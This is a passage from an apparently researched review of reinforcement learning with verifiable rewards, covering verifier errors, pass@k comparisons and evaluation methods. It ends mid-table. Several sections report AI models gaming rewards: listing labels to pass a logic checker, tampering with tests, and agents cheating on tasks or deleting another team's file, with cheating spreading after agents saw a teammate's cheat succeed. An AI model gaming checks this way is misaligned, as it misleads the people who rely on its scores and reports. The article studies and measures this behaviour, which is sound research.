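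The predictions were good because the models made the same mistakes before training. Zhang looked at 11 frequent errors and sampled new programs from the untrained models. Among the incorrect programs that passed the original tests, nine of the errors were at least as common before training as after. GRPO also gives a false positive no advantage over a correct program in the same group, since both earn the same reward. Training favours wrong code over correct code only when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

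Longer training might still have led the models to exploit the leak, so Zhang trained the other two model families for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of groups where every accepted program was wrong. The result is fairly strong for the deepseek model, but for Llama the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. These results cover models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs, and the longer runs used the same 250 tasks.

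### A logic benchmark where reward and skill parted

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of rewards rising without skill. Its benchmark, SLR-Bench, describes a set of trains, labels each as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels for those trains, so a model could pass by listing the labels without finding a rule.

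To detect this, Helff and colleagues rechecked each answer after renaming the trains, which breaks a list of labels but not a real rule.

They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one with each checker. In the run with the original checker, both checkers' rewards rose together until about step 250, when the stricter checker's reward levelled off while the original's kept climbing. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero. The exact step at which the rewards diverged is uncertain because there was only one run per checker, but a test at step 200 would have shown nothing wrong.

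Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these tasks to finished models. The table covers the 250 hardest. The last column is the true accuracy plus the share of answers that passed only the original checker.

| Model | True accuracy | Answers that passed only the original checker | Score with the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
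| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The original checker would reverse the ranking of the three GPT-5 models, putting one that solved 3% of the tasks ahead of one that solved half. More reasoning also made the problem worse. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini produced no such answers at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

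Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR, though they had to presume how developers trained the closed models. No model without RLVR showed it, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR. OLMo-3.1 gave 13 such answers in total, while its predecessor, OLMo-3 32B, which had less reinforcement learning, gave none. The controlled training runs are better evidence that the checker caused the behaviour.

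The two cases may differ because of how widely a single shortcut works. Listing labels passes on every logic task, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on all the others. A mistake that the checker accepts in an MBPP program usually helps on only one task. Correct answers were also rare on the harder logic tasks, which left the model with few other ways to earn a reward. Neither study tested this explanation.

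### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the effect of verifier errors on training depends more on the errors' structure than on their rate.

Suppose first that errors are random, so that they depend only on whether an answer is right. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

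J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference, J, guides learning. With a at 10% and b at 5%, J is 0.85, and correct answers still have a clear advantage. As long as J is positive, learning is slower but goes in the right direction. At zero the rewards provide no learning signal, and below zero training favours wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the updates but not their direction.

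Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment covered by the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2). With accurate rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. If the training budget is fixed, random errors can lower the final score as well as delay learning.

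Random verifier errors do not inflate a gain, because the model cannot raise the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts by changing what it writes. It can raise that share if the verifier wrongly accepts answers with some recognisable feature, because those answers earn more reward and training makes them more common. If nearly every wrong answer comes to have the feature, the reported score approaches 100% regardless of true accuracy.

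Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. With one error, the model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. With another, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third, which worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the starting model produced the rewarded feature and how much extra reward the feature brought. A low error rate at the start therefore gives little protection if the model can learn to produce the rewarded feature.

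Unintentional errors in a checker can have the same effect. Five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed when a language model served as the judge. When the reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after researchers rephrased the answers. But some models don't learn to exploit such weaknesses. In an environment where models could tamper with the tests, only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

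The survey's proposed reporting protocol includes measuring a verifier's error rate at both the start and the end of training, because the rate can change as the model does. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, as 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen models. The survey found no training studies on verifiers for agents, which carry out long tasks using tools.

### How often current agents cheat

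For agents, the available evidence comes from tests of finished models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. It lists the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The table combines rates from the tracker's front page with others from a news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

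| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The order of the best models is uncertain because, according to Faisal, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But that interval is far too narrow to explain the gap between the best models and the last two.

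These figures are shares of all runs, not false-positive rates. Some of the cheating, such as deleting another team's file, crosses a boundary without necessarily fooling a checker. The figures do suggest how much cheating could distort a benchmark. Cheating in 1% of runs can add at most one point to an agent's pass rate. If the agent cheats in half of its runs, a large part of its score could be false, and a ten-point lead over another agent may not reflect greater skill.

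Estimates of how often agents cheat also differ widely between audits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating, so cheating added at most 15.4 points. The true effect may be smaller, because an agent that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. NIST warns that its current detection tool may miss cases.

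Cheating rates also depend on the instructions models receive and on what they see other agents do. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although cheating increased in four models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed.

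Using a different prompt in the second of two tests could therefore alter an agent's score by changing how often it cheats, and so could training. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks honestly before training and passes another 3% by cheating, and after training the figures are 42% and 15%. Its pass rate rises by 14 points, but only 2 of those points come from honest solutions. Measuring the honest gain requires auditing the transcripts from both tests, because an audit of the trained agent alone would not show how often the agent cheated before training.

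## The pass@k comparison of starting and trained models

Auditing an agent's transcripts can separate honest solutions from cheating, but it can't show whether the model could already have produced the honest ones before training. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues studied this by giving starting and trained models many attempts at each problem. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model keeps failing. Trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then solved more problems. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, named the paper a runner-up for its 2025 best paper award.

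### How the two curves can cross

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, can fall during training even while pass@1 rises. Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
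| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model scores higher than the starting model with up to six attempts and lower with seven or more. Its score can't rise above 50% because it never solves B, while the starting model gets full credit for B if it succeeds just once in 256 attempts.

No finite number of attempts can establish that a success rate is exactly zero. If training had cut the success rate on B to 0.1% instead, there would still be a 77% chance that all 256 attempts failed. The trained model would need about 5,200 attempts to match the starting model's chance of solving B in 256. The curves can therefore cross because training has made solutions rare, even if the trained model can still produce them.

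### Models, tests and results

Most of the trained models were public releases from other groups.

| Subject | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME'24, AMC'23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
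| Maths with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per maths answer. They drew 128 answers per question on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the much smaller AIME'24 and AMC'23. They calculated pass@k with the usual unbiased estimator.

On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 of the 272 questions. On AIME'24, the strong trained models Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B led their starting models by nearly 30 points at small k but fell behind them as k increased. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

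The success rates on individual questions help explain this. On Minerva, training Qwen2.5-7B increased the number of questions the model almost always got right and reduced the number it got right only 10% or 20% of the time. It also increased the number the model never got right. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

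### Six algorithms, and a smaller loss

To check whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They then tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
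| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |

The six algorithms gave similar results. On the new Omni-MATH problems, every trained model's pass@1 was 41 to 45 points below the starting model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues call this difference the sampling efficiency gap and treat it as room for improvement, because it counts problems that the starting model sometimes solves but the trained model does not yet solve reliably.

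The table is much weaker evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. At k = 256 on Omni-MATH, three trained models are slightly behind the starting model and three are slightly ahead. On MATH-500, all six trained models are ahead, by one to six questions. The curves may cross at a larger k, but up to 256 these runs do not match the paper's claim that starting models overtake trained ones on every benchmark.

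The loss in pass@256 became clearer with longer training. Extending GRPO from 150 to 450 steps lowered pass@256 from 68.3% to 63.9% on Omni-MATH and from 97.2% to 95.4% on MATH-500, while pass@1 rose on both.

### Which problems the models solved

A trained model with a lower pass@k could still have new abilities, because it could solve some problems that the starting model failed while failing a larger number that the starting model solved. Yue and colleagues therefore also listed the problems that each model solved. On AIME'24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a published extract from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had failed.

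Across the two lists, the trained models no longer solved eight problems that the starting models had solved, and they solved one new problem. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the loss is probably real. Gains are harder to rule out because the lists cover only about 80 problems and two pairs of models.

A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one sound solution.

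| Test | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME'24 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Maths with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The starting models' rare successes were therefore mostly real solutions. But the check covered only 39 problems for the starting models, and 25 of them came from a grade-school test. For AIME'24, where the dispute over guessing matters most, the evidence is six problems. (Yue and colleagues left out a seventh because its solution skipped steps and they could not tell whether it was sound.)

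### Perplexity, temperature and distillation

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the starting model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is low for predictable text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token))

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. They took two AIME'24 problems and sampled 16 answers to each from both Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version. To the starting model, the trained model's answers were about as predictable as the more predictable of its own answers. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the starting model was likely to write such solutions itself.

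Besides using few problems, the test averages over all the tokens in an answer, which can hide a very unlikely step. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.9. The answer's perplexity is 1.11. If one crucial token has a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the starting model would almost never produce that token. Low perplexity therefore shows that most of the tokens are likely under the starting model, but a solution can depend on a few that are not.

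The curves may also cross because the trained model's answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC'23. The trained model then did slightly better at large k but still trailed the starting model, so lower variety explains only part of the loss.

The sampling settings may explain some of the rest. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 86% and another 14%. A temperature of 0.6 sharpens this to about 95.4% and 4.6%. A top-p of 0.95 then removes the second token, so the model can never write a solution that starts with it. This happens more often to a confident model, so the trained model might still solve some of its lost problems if it sampled from its full probabilities.

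Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed above its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along the whole pass@k curve. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of solved problems when training supplies one. It is less informative about reinforcement learning, since the distilled model was given worked solutions, while the models trained with reinforcement learning had to find their own.

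### Guessing at large k

With 1,024 attempts, uniform random guesses among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would include the right one 64% of the time. On a 30-question exam, that is about 19 questions, the same number the trained model solved in the list above. A high pass@1,024 on this exam is therefore weak evidence of capability, though this does not mean that the trained model was guessing.

Guessing alone can also make the pass@k curves cross. Suppose neither model can solve a question that has 1,000 possible answers. If the starting model guesses uniformly at random 1,024 times, it has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. If the trained model gives only 20 different answers across its attempts, each no more likely to be right than any other number, its chance is 2%. The starting model would then appear able to solve a wider range of problems only because its guesses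 are more varied.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME'24 questions many times without reasoning, then removed the questions it sometimes got right, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The curves for the remaining 18 questions looked much as before. The filter should remove many lucky hits, but a model that writes out flawed reasoning may guess differently from one that answers immediately. Together, the filter and the hand checks make it unlikely that guessing is the whole explanation, but they don't show how much it contributes.

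### Requiring a minimum success rate

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposed Cover@τ, a measure that excludes rare successes. It is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the starting model covers both problems at a threshold of 1% and the trained model covers one. At 10%, each model covers one. At 50%, the trained model still covers one and the starting model covers none.

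If G(τ) is the share of problems covered at threshold τ, then pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × G(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

For k = 1, all thresholds have the same weight, which gives the ordinary average success rate. As k grows, the weight shifts towards the lowest thresholds, and at k = 256 about 92% of it falls on thresholds below 1%. A comparison at large k therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds occasionally, rather than on how reliably it succeeds.

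Dragoi and colleagues illustrated the problem with probability questions from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated maths problems. The test set for these questions had only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts, but guessing uniformly at random among the 30 answers would reach about 99% with only 128. On a harder version of the test, the starting model was far ahead of the trained models at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply when a problem counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of attempts were correct.

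They also trained the model with five reinforcement learning methods and tested it on unfamiliar variants of five OMEGA tasks. The table shows the average results for the starting model and two of these methods. KL-Cov is meant to preserve variety by restraining some of the updates that would reduce it most.

| Model | Pass@1 | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% of attempts |
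|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The trained models are clearly more useful to someone who needs a dependable answer. But the result does not refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that training makes models more reliable. A 20% threshold measures reliability. It rejects lucky guesses, but it also rejects sound solutions that the model finds once in 50 attempts, so it cannot show which of the rare successes were real.

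### Counting only approved reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate real solutions from lucky ones directly. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and a judge approves the chain of thought. It uses the pass@k formula but replaces the number of correct answers with the number that are both correct and approved.

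One of their examples shows why this might matter. An AIME'24 question describes a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals meet at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the question does not say, and wrongly treated the point where the diagonals meet as a point on the curve. It still gave the correct answer, 480.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. It assessed each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules for accepting a solution: at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its trained version, on five maths tests.

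Using ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues reproduced Yue and colleagues' finding that the starting model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. With CoT-Pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME'24 and AIME'25 up to k = 1,024. The AIME'25 result matters more because that exam came out after the starting model's training data ended. The lead was small on MATH-500 and AMC'23, where the starting model soon found solutions that the judge approved. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. They suggest that this was because the DAPO training data contained only maths problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains many physics questions and answers in other forms.

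They conclude that training does encourage correct reasoning, and support this with a short proof. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group GRPO gives these average advantages:

- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

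Suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation σ of about 0.44. Sound attempts have an average advantage of about 1.46, and unsound ones about −0.36. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

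The proof assumes that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when a model has a flawed habit that happens to give right answers. The proof is also compatible with elicitation, because if the starting model never reasons soundly about a problem, training has no sound attempts to reward. It explains why existing sound reasoning becomes more frequent, which is close to what Yue and colleagues say happens.

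Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and tracked how the reasoning changed. CoT-Pass@k on AIME'24 improved within the first 20 steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, the judge still found faults in the reasoning behind a substantial share of the correct answers. Rewarding correct answers can evidently raise accuracy faster than it improves reasoning.

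### An audit of the judge

CoT-Pass@k depends on the judge detecting bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026) by deliberately damaging solutions. They took 720 correct solutions by two recent Qwen models to maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, then assessed all 3,600 versions by majority vote, using essentially the original instructions. The table gives the share of solutions each judge approved.

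| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less strongly when the same wrong value also appeared in the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the answer agreed with the text before it. The original judge approved most wrong answers too. This casts further doubt on how carefully that judge checks solutions, though it does not directly inflate CoT-Pass@k, which discards wrong answers.

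Changing a number is a mild test of the judges, because later steps may have continued with the right value and a lenient judge could reasonably have treated the change as a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number mattered to the steps after it. The judges might still detect a larger mistake, such as treating a rhombus as a square.

They also measured how much the judge changes the score. At k = 64, the average difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for models from the older Qwen2.5 family and 4.1 points for newer models. One judge, Qwen3.6, approved 61.6% of the older models' correct answers and 94.8% of the newer ones'. For recent models, CoT-Pass@k therefore adds little to pass@k.

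Large k makes this worse, because one mistaken approval is enough to give a model credit for a problem. If a judge wrongly approves 10% of flawed solutions and a model writes 20 flawed solutions that reach the right answer, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 88%. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each solution would lower this to 43%, but voting would not help if the judge made the same mistake each time.

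The audit casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' result but does not overturn it. If their judge had approved nearly everything, CoT-Pass@k would have been close to pass@k, and the trained model would have lost its lead on the AIME exams. The judge must therefore have rejected many of Qwen2.5-32B's correct answers. It may have rejected some sound but brief solutions, because its instructions listed missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. A trained model that writes out more of its work could then score better without reasoning any better. To check whether this happened, people would have to read a random sample of approved and rejected solutions from both models.

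### Programming, and curves that do not cross

Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, because a random program has almost no chance of passing a good set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same kind of crossing on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which is their best evidence that guessing does not cause the whole effect. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ use extra tests to catch wrong programs, although Zhang's study of MBPP+ showed that such tests have faults too. The programming models started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, so these results concern reinforcement learning added to that earlier training.

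Other programming results point the other way. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with reinforcement learning on maths and code, whose developers reported a lasting lead in pass@k on a later version of LiveCodeBench, tested with up to 1,024 attempts. A crossing is therefore not inevitable in programming, and may depend on the training recipe and the starting model.

Newer maths results also vary. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model writes questions from textbook passages and another learns to answer them. The first copy earns a reward when training on its questions would help the second. The model trained from Qwen3-8B-Base stayed ahead of the starting model at every k up to 128 on AIME'24, AIME'25, MATH-500 and a set of problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning,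 the starting model overtook it as early as k = 4. The comparison left out purely multiple-choice tests because models can guess the answers.

The starting and trained models' curves may not cross by k = 128 even if training added no new ability. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 90%. At k = 128, the starting model has only a 12% chance of success, so the trained model appears far ahead. With 5,000 attempts, the starting model would succeed more than 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues used eight times as many attempts on AIME'24, so the two sets of curves do not directly contradict each other.

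Another approach is to choose problems that starting models cannot solve even in many attempts. *MATH-Beyond* is a benchmark of high-school maths problems that common open models with up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve in this way. Two models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, also did poorly on it at k = 1,024. This supports the view that those particular training recipes did little to expand the set of problems the models could solve. The benchmark can still include problems that a starting model is able to solve, since a model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing it 1,024 times in a row.

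### Coverage and usefulness

If the curves cross and guessing is not responsible, the trained model solves fewer of the test's problems than the starting model when both are given more attempts than at the crossing point, under those prompts and sampling settings. Its coverage, the range of problems it solves at least once, is then smaller. It may still have learned a few new solutions while losing a larger number of old ones. The result also does not show that a different training recipe would cause the same loss.

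How useful coverage is in practice depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. In the two-problem example, the starting model solves B about once in 50 attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests could run it until a program passed, so they would do better on B with the starting model. A student without an answer key would have about 49 wrong answers for every right one, and choosing the most common answer would probably not help. The trained model's 90% success rate on A is far more useful to the student than the starting model's rare success on B.

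Coverage also matters for further training, because a question gives GRPO no training signal when every rollout in the group fails. A run that reduces coverage could therefore make later training on hard problems less effective, even if it produces a better model for immediate use.

On long tasks, greater reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. If the starting model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes the task about once in 170,000 attempts, and its pass@1,024 is about 0.6%. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 60% of the time. A test of the whole task with 1,024 attempts would probably show a new ability, even though a test of the individual steps would show only elicitation. Real steps are rarely independent, and models can sometimes correct their mistakes, but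 crossings on short exam problems may still underestimate what training adds on longer tasks.

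## Experiments that look for skills the starting model lacked

To show that training created an ability, researchers need problems that the trained model can solve and the starting model cannot. It is hard to show that the starting model cannot solve a problem, because a model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success.

### What a run of failures shows

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible is

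p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a GRPO group would contain at least one success at that rate.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts | Chance of a success in 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% | 99.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 4.6% | 78% |
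| 16,384 | 0.018% | 0.3% | 9% |

GRPO can reinforce a solution that the model finds only once. A starting model that failed a problem 128 times may therefore still earn rewards on it during ordinary training. If it does, its ability to solve the problem afterwards could come from eliciting a skill it already had.

The bound applies to one problem at a time, and in a long list some solvable problems will go unsolved by chance. Suppose a model solves each of 500 problems in 1% of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, it will fail every attempt on about 138 of them. Another 128 attempts per problem by the same model will solve about 100 of those 138. A count of "unsolved problems that became solvable" therefore needs a control in which the starting model gets a second set of attempts.

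*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible token some probability, so every solution has some chance of being sampled unless the sampling settings exclude it.

### ProRL: longer training on more kinds of task

In 2025, NVIDIA researchers introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argued that starting models catch up with trained ones at large k, when each problem gets many attempts, mainly in subjects where pretraining had prepared them well. They reported that in other subjects, long training let models solve some problems that the starting model had failed at every k tested.

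In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 examples in five areas: maths, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. The puzzles came from 96 tasks in Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours, more than 80 times as many as one run in *Spurious Rewards*, though on different processors. A small penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled or scores fell, the team replaced the reference with a recent version of the model, which often allowed training to continue.

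The average score rose by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format. The starting model put its puzzle answers in a box instead of the answer tags the instructions asked for, so it did badly even on simple arithmetic. The trained model often made little progress on several harder groups of puzzles. Liu, Diao and colleagues suggest that it lacked either the basic reasoning skills or the background knowledge for them.

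Wu, Xuan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested the model with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per maths question and 16,384 per puzzle. They sorted the questions by which model solved them at least once. The table includes four larger models from other projects.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
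| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. When successes are very rare, which model solves a question depends on luck, but luck should produce about as many gains as losses. A split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven for that. Some of the 48 gains may still be luck, and only nine of them are in maths.

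On the puzzles, the comparison depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL scored 96% on the first attempt and the starting model scored 12%, but with 2,048 attempts per question, both solved every question. The starting model caught up in this way on nine puzzle tasks. On three others it ended ahead, including one about counting legs, where it solved 40% of the questions in 1,024 attempts and ProRL solved 30%. ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts on another three: arc_1d, boxnet, and colouring a graph with 20 vertices. Those three are the best support for ProRL's original claim. But a lead that lasts is weaker evidence than a task on which the starting model never succeeds, and even the largest number of attempts can't rule out a success rate of about 0.02%.

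The AIME'24 comparison is almost uninformative because random guessing would find almost every answer in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the questions, compared with 83.3% for ProRL's first version.

Even ProRL may have used too few rollouts per question. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training version 2, whose progress had levelled off after 3,000 steps, and raised the number of rollouts per question from 16 to 512. Its maths scores rose again, while further training with 16 rollouts lowered them. This fits the fact that larger groups are more likely to contain rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. A plateau in training is therefore not necessarily the limit of what the model can learn.

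### A curriculum for problems with no correct rollout

When all rollouts fail, GRPO learns nothing from the problem, however often it comes up. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems useful by repeating three stages:

1. The model attempts each training problem 256 times. This separates the problems it solves easily from those it solves rarely or never.
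2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve. The model learns to imitate them.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of difficulties that includes unsolved problems, along with enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, across five models and three maths tests. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. The table shows the results on MATH-500, where guessing is less of a problem than on the AIME.

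| Model | Starting pass@1 | Starting pass@256 | Pass@256 after ordinary RLVR | Pass@256 after the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
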